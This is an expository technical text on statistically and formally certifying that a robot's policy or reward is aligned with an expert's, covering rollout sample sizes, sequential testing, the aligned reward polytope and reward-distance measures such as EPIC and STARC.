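| Failures seen | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

One proposal is to add runs only while certification still looks feasible, but the numbers in the table are valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is just above 5%, and the tester checks after 45 runs, then after 77 if there was a failure, and then after 105. The chance of a false pass is about 10% at the first check, but rises to 15% by the second and 18% by the third.

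### The fewest samples that could suffice

The table shows that the number of samples needed rises steeply as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. In *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes*, Ariu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed for a related problem, which is to decide whether a policy's value is above a threshold with at most a δ chance of error, using as few samples as possible. As in the work of Akshay and colleagues, the tester knows the policy but not the environment's transition probabilities.

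The lower bound on the number of samples depends on the most similar environment in which the correct answer would be different. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and that one, averaged over the samples. D measures how much evidence one sample gives, on average, for telling the two apart. When the allowed chance of error, δ, is small, any reliable test needs at least about ln(1/δ) / D samples on average.

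Finding the most similar environment that reverses the answer is difficult because such environments don't form a simple region. In one example, the policy is above the threshold in two environments but below it in an even mixture of the two. Swapping the roles of the policy and the environment solves this, and the resulting algorithm provably reaches the lower bound as δ shrinks. In tests with two, three and five states, a simplified version that the proof doesn't cover needed fewer samples than an adaptation of an earlier method.

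The same calculation works at S, where the policy is the unknown. For ε = 0.5, the answer changes at an error rate of 7.7%. For a robot that never errs, D is 0.080, and ln(20) / 0.080 is 37.3, which rounds up to the 38 answers found earlier. For the slipping robot, with its 5% error rate, D is only 0.0059, which gives about 510. D shrinks roughly with the square of the gap between the robot's error rate and the 7.7% limit, so halving the gap requires about four times as many samples.

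### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs are much cheaper than real ones, but a simulator can be wrong in ways that nobody has measured. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by testing some cases both in simulation and on the real robot. Suppose the robot averages 0.60 in the real cases and 0.70 in simulations of the same cases, so the simulator overestimates the score by 0.10. If the robot averages 0.75 in many further simulations, the corrected estimate is 0.65. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both the correction and the simulated average.

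A robot arm picked up and placed toy kitchen items, and was scored on partial progress as well as full success. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the width of the 90% confidence interval for one policy fell from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer real tests than real testing alone would have needed to get the same interval. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the method needed over 20% fewer real tests. Without the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about zero and the simulations gave no benefit.

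More simulations can't narrow the interval indefinitely, because the correction still depends on the 60 paired tests. The guarantee also assumes the extra simulated cases come from the same distribution as the real ones. In this experiment, the simulated cases came from a separate library of 3D models, which the researchers filtered to resemble the real objects.

### Comparing two policies

When the question is whether one policy is better than another, both success rates are uncertain, and small differences take many runs to detect. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 runs of each policy, for a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

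The tester may want to stop early if the difference turns out to be large, but repeating an ordinary test after every few runs raises the false alarm rate, as in the three-check example above. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that divides the permitted 5% among all the planned checks. On a towel-folding task, where two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs, STEP could have stopped after 19 to 23 runs of each. When two other policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, STEP reached no decision, and the researchers estimate that it would have needed about 500 runs of each.

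STEP works only with success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1. It works like a series of bets that the new policy is better. The tester starts with one unit of money and runs both policies once per round. If their scores are r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old, the tester multiplies the money by

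1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the round. If the new policy is no better, the money doesn't grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches twenty units is then at most one in twenty. So the tester can check after every round and declare the new policy better as soon as the money reaches twenty. With a stake of 0.5, eight straight rounds in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

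The paper's proof supports the claim that if the new policy is no better, the test declares it better at most 5% of the time. The theorem describes this 5% differently, as the chance that the new policy is no better once the test has declared it better.

Scoring partial progress reduced the number of runs needed to reach a decision. On existing data from five simulated tasks with 2,000 runs in total, N-SCORE needed 598 runs using progress scores, while STEP needed 1,280 using only success or failure. On five physical robot tasks with 500 runs in total, N-SCORE needed 286 and STEP needed 376. An older general method needed only 260 on the physical robot, so most of the saving seems to come from the progress scores rather than from N-SCORE itself. However, tests on progress scores compare average progress instead of success rates, and a policy can make more progress on average without finishing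 the task more often.

### When the other policy is a person

To check whether a robot matches a human expert, a tester can treat the expert as the second policy. If the expert's success rate is already known, it serves as a fixed threshold. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate it from the expert's attempts.

Vincent and colleagues compared two robot policies by computing a 97.5% lower bound for one and a 97.5% upper bound for the other, so both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. The same method works for a robot and a person. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20 of 20 attempts and the person in 18 of 20. The robot's lower bound is 83.2% and the person's upper bound is 98.8%. Although the robot did better, we can't rule out from these results that it is 15 points worse. If the person never fails, the person's upper bound is 100%, and no number of runs can show that the robot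 is better.

Failing to find a difference between the robot's and the person's success rates doesn't show that they are equal, as Snyder and colleagues point out about the carrot task. The tester has to choose a margin and show that the robot is worse by no more than that. Suppose both have a true success rate of 90%, the margin is ten points, and the tester wants 95% confidence and an 80% chance of showing that the robot is within the margin. By the usual normal approximation, about 56 robot runs are enough if the tester already knows the person's rate. If not, the robot and the person each need about 112 attempts, for a total of about 224, four times as many.

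People also tire and improve with practice, so their later attempts may not be comparable with their earlier ones. One precaution is to mix the order of the attempts. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a robotics team that compares policies this way, randomising their order within each starting condition and keeping the evaluation blind.

When people nearly always succeed at a task, speed may be more informative than success rate. *PhAIL* (2026) measures how long robots and people take to move objects between bins on the same equipment. For each time t, it compares the share of attempts each has completed by then. If the robot sometimes fails beyond recovery, its share levels off below 100%, so one comparison shows both slowness and failure.

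### What conditions a certificate covers

Rollouts bound average performance over the conditions that the tester sampled. The definition of alignment is much stricter, because it requires a small loss from every state. If the tester chooses starting states at random, the loss from each state is at most the average loss divided by the probability of starting there, since losses are never negative. With five equally likely starting states, an average loss of 0.1 guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 from each. With 10,000, the tester would have to certify an average loss of 0.00005 to guarantee the same limit.

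The bounds also assume that the runs are independent and that conditions stay the same. *Physical AI* warns that runs may be correlated because they share equipment or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously. Vincent and colleagues give the example of light changing as the sun sets. A hundred runs in one afternoon may therefore contain less information than the formulas assume.

Runs in one setting, however many, give no bound for another. In one of the STEP experiments, a robot cleaned up a spill in 80% of 50 runs with a white towel and a short blue mug, similar to those in its training. With a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug, the same policy succeeded in 28% of runs.

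## When does knowing a robot's reward function allow an exact test?

A rollout gives the tester information about the states the robot visited. If the robot is rational, she can learn about every state from its reward weights. If the robot reports its weights truthfully, a single query may be enough for an exact test, but it is difficult to decide which weights should pass.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

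The careful robot would fail a test that required the expert's exact reward weights, so the tester needs to know which differences between rewards are harmless.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) lists the ways a reward can change without changing the optimal policies. One is to multiply it by a positive constant. Another is potential shaping, which picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 at D1 and 0 everywhere else. The robot then gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when it moves from S to D1, and loses 5 one step later when it leaves. That loss is also worth 4.5 when discounted back to S, so D1 is no more attractive than before.

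Skalse and colleagues also give the exact condition for two rewards R₁ and R₂ to have the same optimal policies. There must be a function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the optimal value function for R₂. The condition fixes which actions are best but leaves open how much worse the others are, so a great many rewards satisfy it.

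A tester can accept even more rewards than this, because every policy that is optimal for the robot only needs to be optimal for the expert too. If the expert has no preference between two routes and the robot's reward favors the first, the robot has fewer optimal policies than the expert but still behaves well.

### Rewards that permit too much

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, their condition for a policy π is

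(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R lists the rewards of all the states, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the transition probabilities when the robot follows π and when it takes action a in every state. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of values Vπ. The condition therefore requires that switching from π to a for one step never raises the average value of the next state.

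Brown and colleagues call the set of rewards that meet this condition the consistent reward set of π. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the name "feasible reward set", and Larian and colleagues use "behavioral equivalence class". With linear rewards, the condition becomes

w · (μπ(s, a) − μπ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state s, every action a that π takes there and every alternative b, where μπ is the discounted feature count.

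A robot can have reward weights in the set that makes the expert's policy optimal and still not match the expert's policy. The set always contains the all-zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, so a robot with that reward would pass the test whatever its policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the all-zero reward a degenerate solution. Ng and Russell dealt with degeneracy by choosing a reward that separates the observed policy from its alternatives as much as possible.

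Excluding the all-zero reward is not enough. The weights (−1, −2.8, 10) make the two routes from S worth exactly the same. The expert's policy is optimal under these weights, so they belong to the consistent reward set. But a policy that goes through the hazard every time is also optimal under them, and it loses 6.48 by the expert's standard.

### The aligned reward polytope

The set that the tester wants is the one Brown and colleagues call the aligned reward set. Write OPT(R) for the set of all optimal policies under a reward R, including those that randomise. If R is the expert's reward, the aligned reward set contains every reward R′ for which

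OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R).

A rational robot with such a reward is exactly aligned, since its policy is in the first set and therefore in the second. The definition is hard to check directly, because the tester would have to find all of the robot's optimal policies. Brown and colleagues replace it with a list of inequalities. Let π∗ be an optimal policy for the expert. For every state s, every action a that is optimal there by the expert's reward and every action b that is not, the robot's weights w′ must satisfy

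w′ · (μπ∗(s, a) − μπ∗(s, b)) > 0.

The weights that satisfy all of these inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. The important difference from the consistent reward set is that the inequalities are strict, which excludes the boundary, including the all-zero reward. "Polytope" is slightly loose, because any positive multiple of passing weights also passes, so the region extends to infinity. It is bounded only if we limit the length of w′, as Larian and colleagues do when they measure the volume of such regions.

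In the example, the robot has a real choice only at S and D2, so there are two inequalities. Let d, h and g be its weights for dry, hazard and goal. Subtracting the short route's feature counts, (1, 0.9, 0.81), from the long route's, (2.71, 0, 0.729), gives

1.71d − 0.9h − 0.081g > 0.

At D2, going on gives (1, 0, 0.9), and staying for one step before going on gives (1.9, 0, 0.81). The difference gives

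−0.9d + 0.09g > 0.

The table shows the left-hand side of each inequality for several sets of weights.

| Robot | Weights (d, h, g) | At S | At D2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own weights | (−1, −10, 10) | 6.48 | 1.80 | pass |
| Careful | (−1, −5, 10) | 1.98 | 1.80 | pass |
| Hasty | (−1, −1, 10) | −1.62 | 1.80 | fail |
| Loitering | (2, −10, 10) | 11.61 | −0.90 | fail |
| Indifferent between the routes | (−1, −2.8, 10) | 0 | 1.80 | fail |
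| All-zero | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | fail |

The expert's weights pass in any task because the expert's best actions are by definition worth more than the others. If the dry and goal weights match the expert's, any hazard weight below −2.8 passes.

Some passing rewards are very different from the expert's. A robot with weights (−1, −2, −5) is penalized for reaching the goal, but it passes, scoring 0.495 at S and 0.45 at D2. It heads for the goal because arriving ends the episode, and losing 5 points once is better than losing a point at every step forever. In this task it behaves exactly as the expert wants. If we drew weights at random, with every direction equally likely, about 8% would pass.

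### Why a pass proves alignment

Every reward in the polytope is in the aligned reward set (Brown and colleagues, Lemma 1). Suppose the robot's reward R′ has weights w′ that satisfy all the inequalities, and suppose for now that the expert has exactly one best action in every state.

The product of w′ and a feature count is an action value under the robot's reward. So the inequalities mean that in every state s, for the expert's best action a and every other action b,

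Qπ∗(s, a) > Qπ∗(s, b), with both values computed from R′.

If the robot followed π∗, deviated from it once and then returned to it, it would lose value by its own reward.

A policy is optimal if no single deviation can improve it (the policy improvement theorem). Vπ∗ then satisfies the Bellman optimality equations for R′. These equations have only one solution, so Vπ∗ is the optimal value function, and the expert's policy is also optimal under the robot's reward.

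Because π∗ is optimal under R′, Qπ∗ equals Q∗, and the inequality above becomes Q∗(s, a) > Q∗(s, b) under R′. The expert's best action is therefore the robot's only optimal action in every state. A rational robot takes only optimal actions, so it always takes the expert's best action, and its loss is zero.

Brown and colleagues present the inequalities only as a sufficient condition, but they are also necessary when the expert has a unique best action in every state. OPT(R) then contains only π∗. Suppose R′ is in the aligned reward set. Every reward has at least one optimal policy, so OPT(R′) must also contain only π∗. If one of the inequalities failed, then in some state an action b would be worth at least as much to the robot as the expert's action. A policy that took b there and followed π∗ everywhere else would also be optimal under R′, which contradicts π∗ being the only optimal policy.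 So all the inequalities hold, and the polytope and the aligned reward set are the same.

The test can still fail a robot that happens to behave well. A robot with weights (−1, −2.8, 10) might take the long route every time, but it fails the test because its weights don't rule out the other route.

### When the expert is indifferent

If the expert has two equally good actions somewhere, the test can go wrong in both directions.

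For a false negative, suppose there is a second long route from S, through two carpeted places with no choices along the way. The expert gives carpet, a new feature, the same weight as dry floor, −1, so the two long routes are tied. The inequalities require each of them to beat the route through the hazard. A robot with the careful robot's weights and a carpet weight of −3 values the dry route at 4.58, the hazard route at 2.6 and the carpeted route at 1.16. It always takes the dry route and is exactly aligned, but it fails the test because it prefers the hazard to the carpet.

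A false positive is more serious, since a pass is supposed to be a proof. Suppose there is no carpet and a robot in the hazard can continue either to G or to a second goal, G′, which also ends the episode. The expert values both goals at +10, so the expert still prefers the long route from S. Both actions in the hazard are optimal, so they add no inequality. If the tester computes the feature counts with an expert policy that continues to G, the two inequalities don't change, and neither includes the weight for G′. A robot with the careful robot's weights and a weight of 20 for G′ therefore passes. But it values the short route at −1 − 4.5 + 16.2 = 10.7, so it always goes through the hazard and loses 6.48.

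Brown and colleagues also state Lemma 1 for experts with ties, and this example contradicts it. The proof has a gap where it uses the policy improvement theorem, which requires that no deviation improves on π∗. The inequalities only cover deviations to actions that the expert considers worse. Testing with an expert policy that splits evenly between the two goals would catch this robot, but not a robot that values G′ at 14.

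The lemma holds if the inequalities are satisfied for every deterministic policy that is optimal for the expert. Let σ be the best of those policies by the robot's reward. No deviation to a tied action improves on σ, because σ already resolves the ties in the best way. By the inequalities for σ, every deviation to a worse action is strictly worse for the robot. So σ is optimal under R′, and no action the expert considers worse can be optimal for the robot. In the example, the policy that continues to G′ adds an inequality that the robot fails, with a score of −6.12.

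The number of expert policies doubles with every two-way tie, so twenty ties give about a million. A fix that takes less work is to keep one expert policy and also require that the robot doesn't prefer any tied action to the one this policy takes. This restores the proof, but the test then fails more aligned robots.

Many ties are harmless. If two tied actions have identical feature counts, such as two corridors of the same length and floor, no choice of weights can distinguish them, and the original test is exact in both directions. Ties cause trouble when different feature counts happen to give the same total. This almost never happens when the expert's weights are drawn at random from a continuous range. Brown and colleagues used random rewards in their simulated grid tasks, which may be why the weight test made no mistakes there. Such ties are much more common when a person writes the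 weights by hand and gives every goal a round value like +10.

### One test for every robot

A tester who knows the robot's reward weights w′ could also compute the robot's optimal policy and evaluate it by the expert's reward. Brown and colleagues point out that this is computationally demanding and has to be repeated for each robot. Their inequalities depend only on the expert's reward and the environment, so the tester solves for the expert's policy once and stores the feature-count differences as the rows of a matrix Δ. Testing each robot then requires no further planning. The tester computes Δw′ and checks that every entry is positive.

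For a task with 10,000 states, four actions and a unique best action in every state, the matrix has 30,000 rows. Most of them are usually redundant, meaning that the other inequalities already imply them. For example, if the robot could also stay at D1, the inequality for that choice would be −0.81d + 0.081g > 0, which is 0.9 times the one for D2.

Other redundant inequalities are harder to spot. Suppose there is a side door from D1 into the hazard. Going on to D2 is better than using the door if

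0.9d − 0.9h > 0.

This is the inequality for S plus 0.9 times the inequality for D2, so every robot that passes at S and D2 will also leave the side door alone. Neither inequality implies this by itself.

Linear programming finds such cases automatically. It is a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the variables must satisfy linear inequalities. To check one inequality, the tester removes it from the list and finds the smallest value its left-hand side can take while the others hold. If that value is zero or more, the inequality is redundant and she leaves it out. Otherwise she puts it back. Brown and colleagues first remove rows that point in almost the same direction, then go through the list once in this way.

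With only two features, at most two inequalities can remain, however many states there are, because the region is a wedge in a plane, with two edges. With three or more features, the number of remaining inequalities has no such limit. A shorter list saves only a little arithmetic for a tester who can read the weights, but it matters more in tests where the tester has to ask the robot a question for each inequality.

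### What the robot and the expert have to share

The proof multiplies the robot's weights by feature counts that the tester computed, so it works only if the robot measures the same features. Suppose the careful robot's water detector is broken and registers the hazard as dry floor. The robot reports its true weights, (−1, −5, 10), and passes the test. But it calculates the value of the short route as −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2 and drives into the water.

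The robot's reward may also depend on a feature that isn't on the expert's list. Suppose D2 has a power socket, and the careful robot gets an extra 3 points for each step it spends beside one. Its weights for the three listed features still pass, but it now earns a net 2 points per step at D2, so it stays there forever, like the loitering robot.

The second problem is fairly easy to solve if the tester knows which features the robot uses. She can add the socket to the list with an expert weight of zero and recompute the counts. The inequality at D2 becomes −0.9d + 0.09g − 0.9x > 0, where x is the weight for the socket, and the robot fails with a score of −0.9. So the expert and the robot don't need identical lists, as long as the tester has one list that covers both and can measure everything on it. This is much harder if the robot's features are the outputs of a neural network that nobody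 has interpreted.

Besides noting that features can be learned, Brown and colleagues respond to this concern by pointing to newer methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain what a person is showing it, and then ask for input about the missing feature. This helps with features the robot lacks, but not with extra ones like the socket. They also argue that a test based on an approximate fit to the expert's reward can still be useful. They support this with a small pilot study in a driving simulator, in which a test built from human preferences was 72% accurate.

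Suppose the tester's linear reward is within δ of the expert's true reward in every state. The value of any policy then differs between the two rewards by at most δ / (1 − γ), so a robot that is optimal under the fitted reward loses at most 2δ / (1 − γ) under the true one. When γ = 0.9, this bound is 20δ, so an error of 0.025 per state allows a loss of up to 0.5. Passing the test with an approximate fit therefore limits the robot's loss but doesn't prove that the robot is optimal under the true reward, and the tester can establish that limit only by bounding the error in every state.

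The robot must also plan with the same discount. A robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) passes narrowly, scoring 0.18 at S. But if it plans with a discount of 0.8 instead of 0.9, it values the long route at 2.68 and the short route at 3.0, so it goes through the hazard. A tester who asks for the weights should also ask for the discount.

The feature counts depend on the transition probabilities, which the tester may have to estimate from data. If each entry of Δ is wrong by at most e, a robot's score on an inequality is wrong by at most e times the sum of the absolute values of the robot's weights. For the careful robot, that sum is 16 and the lowest score is 1.80, so it still passes if no entry is off by more than 0.11. The tester can do the same calculation with the expert's weights to check whether they identified the expert's best actions correctly.

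Komanduru and Honorio use this kind of argument for the related problem of recovering a reward from an optimal policy. The number of samples they need grows roughly with the square of the number of states and with the inverse square of the margin by which the inequalities hold. If the margin is zero, no finite number of samples is enough.

### Robots that are almost rational

Few robots are perfectly rational even under their own reward, because real planners stop before they reach the exact optimum and motors slip. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any simple model of how rewards produce behaviour will be wrong in practice. They focus mainly on inferring what people want, and ask whether a slight error in the model causes a slight or a large error in the conclusion. The same question applies to a test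 that predicts behaviour from rewards.

The performance difference lemma from the previous section gives an answer. Let g(s, a) be the value that a single action loses by the expert's reward, and g′(s, a) the value it loses by the robot's own reward. If a robot passes and the expert has no troublesome ties, every action that is bad for the expert is also bad for the robot. So there is a number c for which g(s, a) ≤ c × g′(s, a) for every state and action. Adding up these losses over a run, as in the lemma, gives

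(loss by the expert's reward) ≤ c × (loss by the robot's own reward).

For the careful robot, the short route loses 6.48 by the expert's reward and 1.98 by its own, so c is about 3.3. If its planner gets within 0.1 of its own optimum from every state, it loses at most 0.33 by the expert's reward. For the robot with weights (−1, −3, 10), c is 6.48 / 0.18 = 36, and the same planning error could lose up to 3.6 by the expert's reward. Both robots pass the exact test, but the second is far more sensitive to small planning errors. A tester who suspects a robot is not fully rational should check how large its scores are as well as whether they are positive.

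### Robots that learned by imitation

The exact test needs a reward, and many robots don't have one. As Gammelli and colleagues explain, engineers can train a policy on the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and a robot trained this way has reward weights that they can report. A robot trained by behaviour cloning has only a rule that turns observations into actions. Like any policy, this rule counts as rational, but that doesn't help the tester.

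She might try to infer weights from the cloned policy by computing its consistent reward set. That set always contains the all-zero reward, so it is never entirely inside the aligned reward polytope. Sometimes the only other rewards in it are on a boundary. Suppose the building has a second place exactly like D2, and the cloned robot goes on at D2, where it had demonstrations, but stays at the second place, where it had none. Going on at D2 is optimal only if g ≥ 10d, and staying at the second place is optimal only if g ≤ 10d. So the robot is rational only under weights with g = 10d, which make it indifferent between going on and staying. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a broader set for agents whose policy falls short of the optimum by an amount in a known range, but allowing for more error generally leaves more rewards to choose from. Computing any of these sets also requires the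 robot's policy in every state, and a tester who has that can check directly whether each action is optimal for the expert.

One can also construct a reward from a cloned policy's action probabilities. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the logarithm of π(a | s) / p(a | s), where p is a uniform prior over the actions. The cloned policy is optimal for this reward when there is also a penalty for moving away from the prior. The reward is meant for improving cloned policies with further training, and it lets that training start from the cloned behaviour instead of quickly unlearning it.

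Such a reward can be misleading evidence of alignment. At S, the slipping robot's reward would be ln(0.95 / 0.5) = 0.64 for the long route and ln(0.05 / 0.5) = −2.30 for the short one. At D2, going on would also be the better action. A rational robot with this reward would always take the long route and go on at D2, so the reward is in the aligned reward set. But the slipping robot goes through the hazard 5% of the time, so it is not aligned even though its reward is. This is possible because Lemma 1 applies only to robots that are optimal in the ordinary sense, and the slipping robot is optimal only in the softened sense.

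Some imitation methods learn action values instead. *RIZE* (2025) builds on one of these, IQ-Learn, which never represents a reward separately. For a fixed policy, each set of action values corresponds to exactly one reward, so a tester could compute the robot's reward from them. But this method also uses a softened objective, so the same problem arises if the robot samples its actions.

If we assume that a robot's randomness follows a softened model, we can infer from its action probabilities how strongly it prefers one action to another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, with the environment and discount fixed, these probabilities determine the difference in value between any two policies, even though the exact reward remains unknown. The slipping robot chooses the long route 19 times as often as the short one. Under such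 a model, the long route is worth ln(19) = 2.94 more to it, in units that depend on how random its choices are. If the robot takes the short route 5% of the time because a wheel sometimes catches, this number depends on how often the wheel catches and doesn't measure what the robot values.

Other researchers treat having a goal as a matter of degree. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely a policy is under two ways of generating policies, one of which produces more goal-directed behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well the pursuit of a given utility function predicts a policy, and allows for agents at every level of competence. A high score would give the tester some reason to treat a cloned robot as if it had a reward. It would not show that the robot shares the expert's goal, because on the second measure a policy that minimises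 the utility can score as high as one that maximises it.

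## What can samples of a robot's rewards or values certify?

A tester can work out a robot's reward weights even if the robot has no list of them to give her, as long as it can report the reward R′(s) for any state she names. Each answer gives her a linear equation, R′(s) = w′ · φ(s), in which only w′ is unknown. Brown and colleagues point out that she needs to ask only about states whose feature lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The largest number of such states is the rank of the feature matrix, which has one row of features for each state. With k features, the rank is at most k, however many states there are.

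In the example, the rank is 3. S, D1 and D2 have the same features, so the tester needs to ask at only one of them, and she asks at S, H and G. The careful robot answers −1, −5 and 10. These are its weights, because each state has only one feature. If G also counted as dry, the answer there would be 9, and the tester would subtract the dry weight of −1 to get 10. With the weights known, she applies the polytope inequalities, and the robot passes with scores of 1.98 at S and 1.80 at D2.

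Sometimes the equations don't determine every weight. Suppose the list also had a feature "indoors", equal to 1 in all five states. This feature is the sum of the other three, so many sets of four weights fit the robot's answers. All of these sets give the same reward in every state, so the tester can drop "indoors" without changing the verdict.

If she asks only the minimum number of questions, she has nothing to check the answers against. The robot that earns 3 extra points beside the power socket at D2 also answers −1, −5 and 10 at S, H and G, so it passes and then stays at D2 forever. One more question, at D2, would expose the difference, because the recovered weights predict −1 there but the robot would answer 2. She can test whether the robot and the expert share their features by asking a few questions beyond the rank.

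### From values to rewards

Some robots can report values instead of rewards. Let V′ and Q′ be the optimal values under the robot's own reward. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ E[V′(s′)].

For the hasty robot at S, Q′(S, short) = 6.2 and V′(H) = 8, so the reward at S is 6.2 − 0.9 × 8 = −1. At H, the reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. Nothing follows G, so the reward there equals the value, 10. The recovered weights are (−1, −1, 10), and the robot fails at S with a score of −1.62.

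Each reward requires one answer for Q′ and one for each possible next state. If an action can lead to at most d states, k features require at most k(d + 1) answers. This limit is six in the example, but three answers are enough because H and G have only one action each, so the same answer can serve as both Q′ and V′.

The tester must know the features and the transition probabilities. With reward samples she needs the probabilities only for the inequalities, but with value samples she also needs them to recover the rewards. Suppose the short route leads to D1 one time in ten, but she believes it always leads to H. The hasty robot then reports Q′(S, short) = 6.04, and she recovers a reward of −1.16 instead of −1.

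She also needs the robot's discount, but she can get this from the values themselves. The reward at S is the same whichever action the robot takes, so it cancels when she subtracts one action value from another:

Q′(S, short) − Q′(S, long) = γ (V′(H) − V′(D1)).

For the hasty robot this is 1.62 = γ × 1.8, so γ = 0.9.

The tester can also use values without recovering any rewards. She asks for Q′ for every action in each state where something can go wrong, and checks that only actions the expert considers best have the highest value. This takes four answers in the example, and she doesn't need to know the robot's features. But the number of answers grows with the number of states. With 10,000 states and four actions, she needs 40,000 answers, while recovering ten weights takes at most 40 if each action has up to three possible next states.

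### Errors in the answers

If each reported reward is wrong by at most η, the score at S, 1.71d − 0.9h − 0.081g, is wrong by at most (1.71 + 0.9 + 0.081)η = 2.691η. The careful robot's score there is 1.98, so errors of up to about 0.73 can't change its verdict. Its inequality at D2 still holds with errors of up to 1.8. A robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) passes at S by only 0.18, so errors of 0.07 can reverse its verdict.

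If the tester knows η, she can still have an exact test by requiring each computed score to be larger than the greatest error it could contain. A robot that passes is certainly aligned, but she will reject some aligned robots with small margins.

Errors in values do more damage. A recovered reward combines one value with 0.9 times another, so an error of η in each can become 1.9η, and the careful robot's verdict is safe only for errors up to about 0.38. When the tester reuses the same three answers, some of the error cancels and the limit rises to 0.40. Comparing action values directly is more robust, because the careful robot's best action leads by 1.98 at S and 1.80 at D2, so its verdict holds for errors of up to 0.9. Recovering the weights first takes fewer questions in a large task but amplifies the errors in the answers.

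If the noise is random and has no known limit, the test becomes approximate. Brown and colleagues suggest linear regression, which finds the weights that best fit all the noisy answers. Suppose the noise in each reported reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the tester asks n times at each of S, H and G. Her estimate of the score at S has a standard error of 1.93/√n. If she passes only robots whose estimated score is at least 1.645 standard errors above zero, a misaligned robot passes at most 5% of the time. The careful robot passes about 80% of the time with six answers per state, or 18 in total. The robot with weights (−1, −3, 10) would need about 714 answers per state to have the same chance, because the number of answers needed is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

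Repeating a query helps only if the noise is different each time. A neural network without randomness repeats the same error every time. The tester can query other states with the same features, such as D1 and D2 instead of S, but this helps only if the errors there are different.

When answers are noisy, the tester's choice of independent states also matters. Suppose a damp patch counts as 0.9 dry and 0.1 hazard. Exact rewards there and at S would determine the hazard weight as well as the reward at H would, but the tester has to divide a small difference by 0.1, which turns an error of η in each answer into an error of up to 19η in the weight. The largest error per answer that leaves the verdict on the careful robot unchanged falls from 0.73 to 0.10.

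### Rewards that are not linear in known features

In a finite task, the tester can always make the reward linear by giving every state its own feature. The exact test still works, but it requires as many reward samples as there are states. This method is no use for a robot arm whose positions vary continuously.

A tester could also construct features that fit approximately. One way is the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), which uses language models to propose a small set of features from a task description, then fits a linear reward to preferences generated by a true reward that could be non-linear. On pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway driving, the fitted rewards matched the true reward's ranking of trajectories more closely than rewards written directly by a language model did. However, agreement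 on a sample of trajectories (500 in this paper) doesn't bound the error in every state.

She could also compare the two rewards state by state and apply the bound from the previous section, which is 20 times the largest difference when γ = 0.9. The careful robot's reward differs from the expert's by 5 at H, so the bound guarantees only that its loss is at most 100, even though its true loss is zero. Researchers have therefore looked for distances that ignore harmless differences between rewards.

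### EPIC and STARC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It first removes any potential shaping by replacing the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term falls and the subtracted average falls equally, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't change if one reward is multiplied by a positive constant.

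When the reward depends only on the state, the adjusted reward is γ times the difference between the next state's reward and the average reward, so EPIC amounts to correlating the two lists of rewards. Both lists must include the end of the episode as a state with reward 0. Otherwise, adding 3 to all of the expert's rewards gives a distance of zero, even though a robot with those rewards would get 2 points per step for staying at D2.

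STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed to take account of the environment's transitions as well. One version replaces the reward with

E[ R(s, a, s′) − Vπ(s) + γVπ(s′) ],

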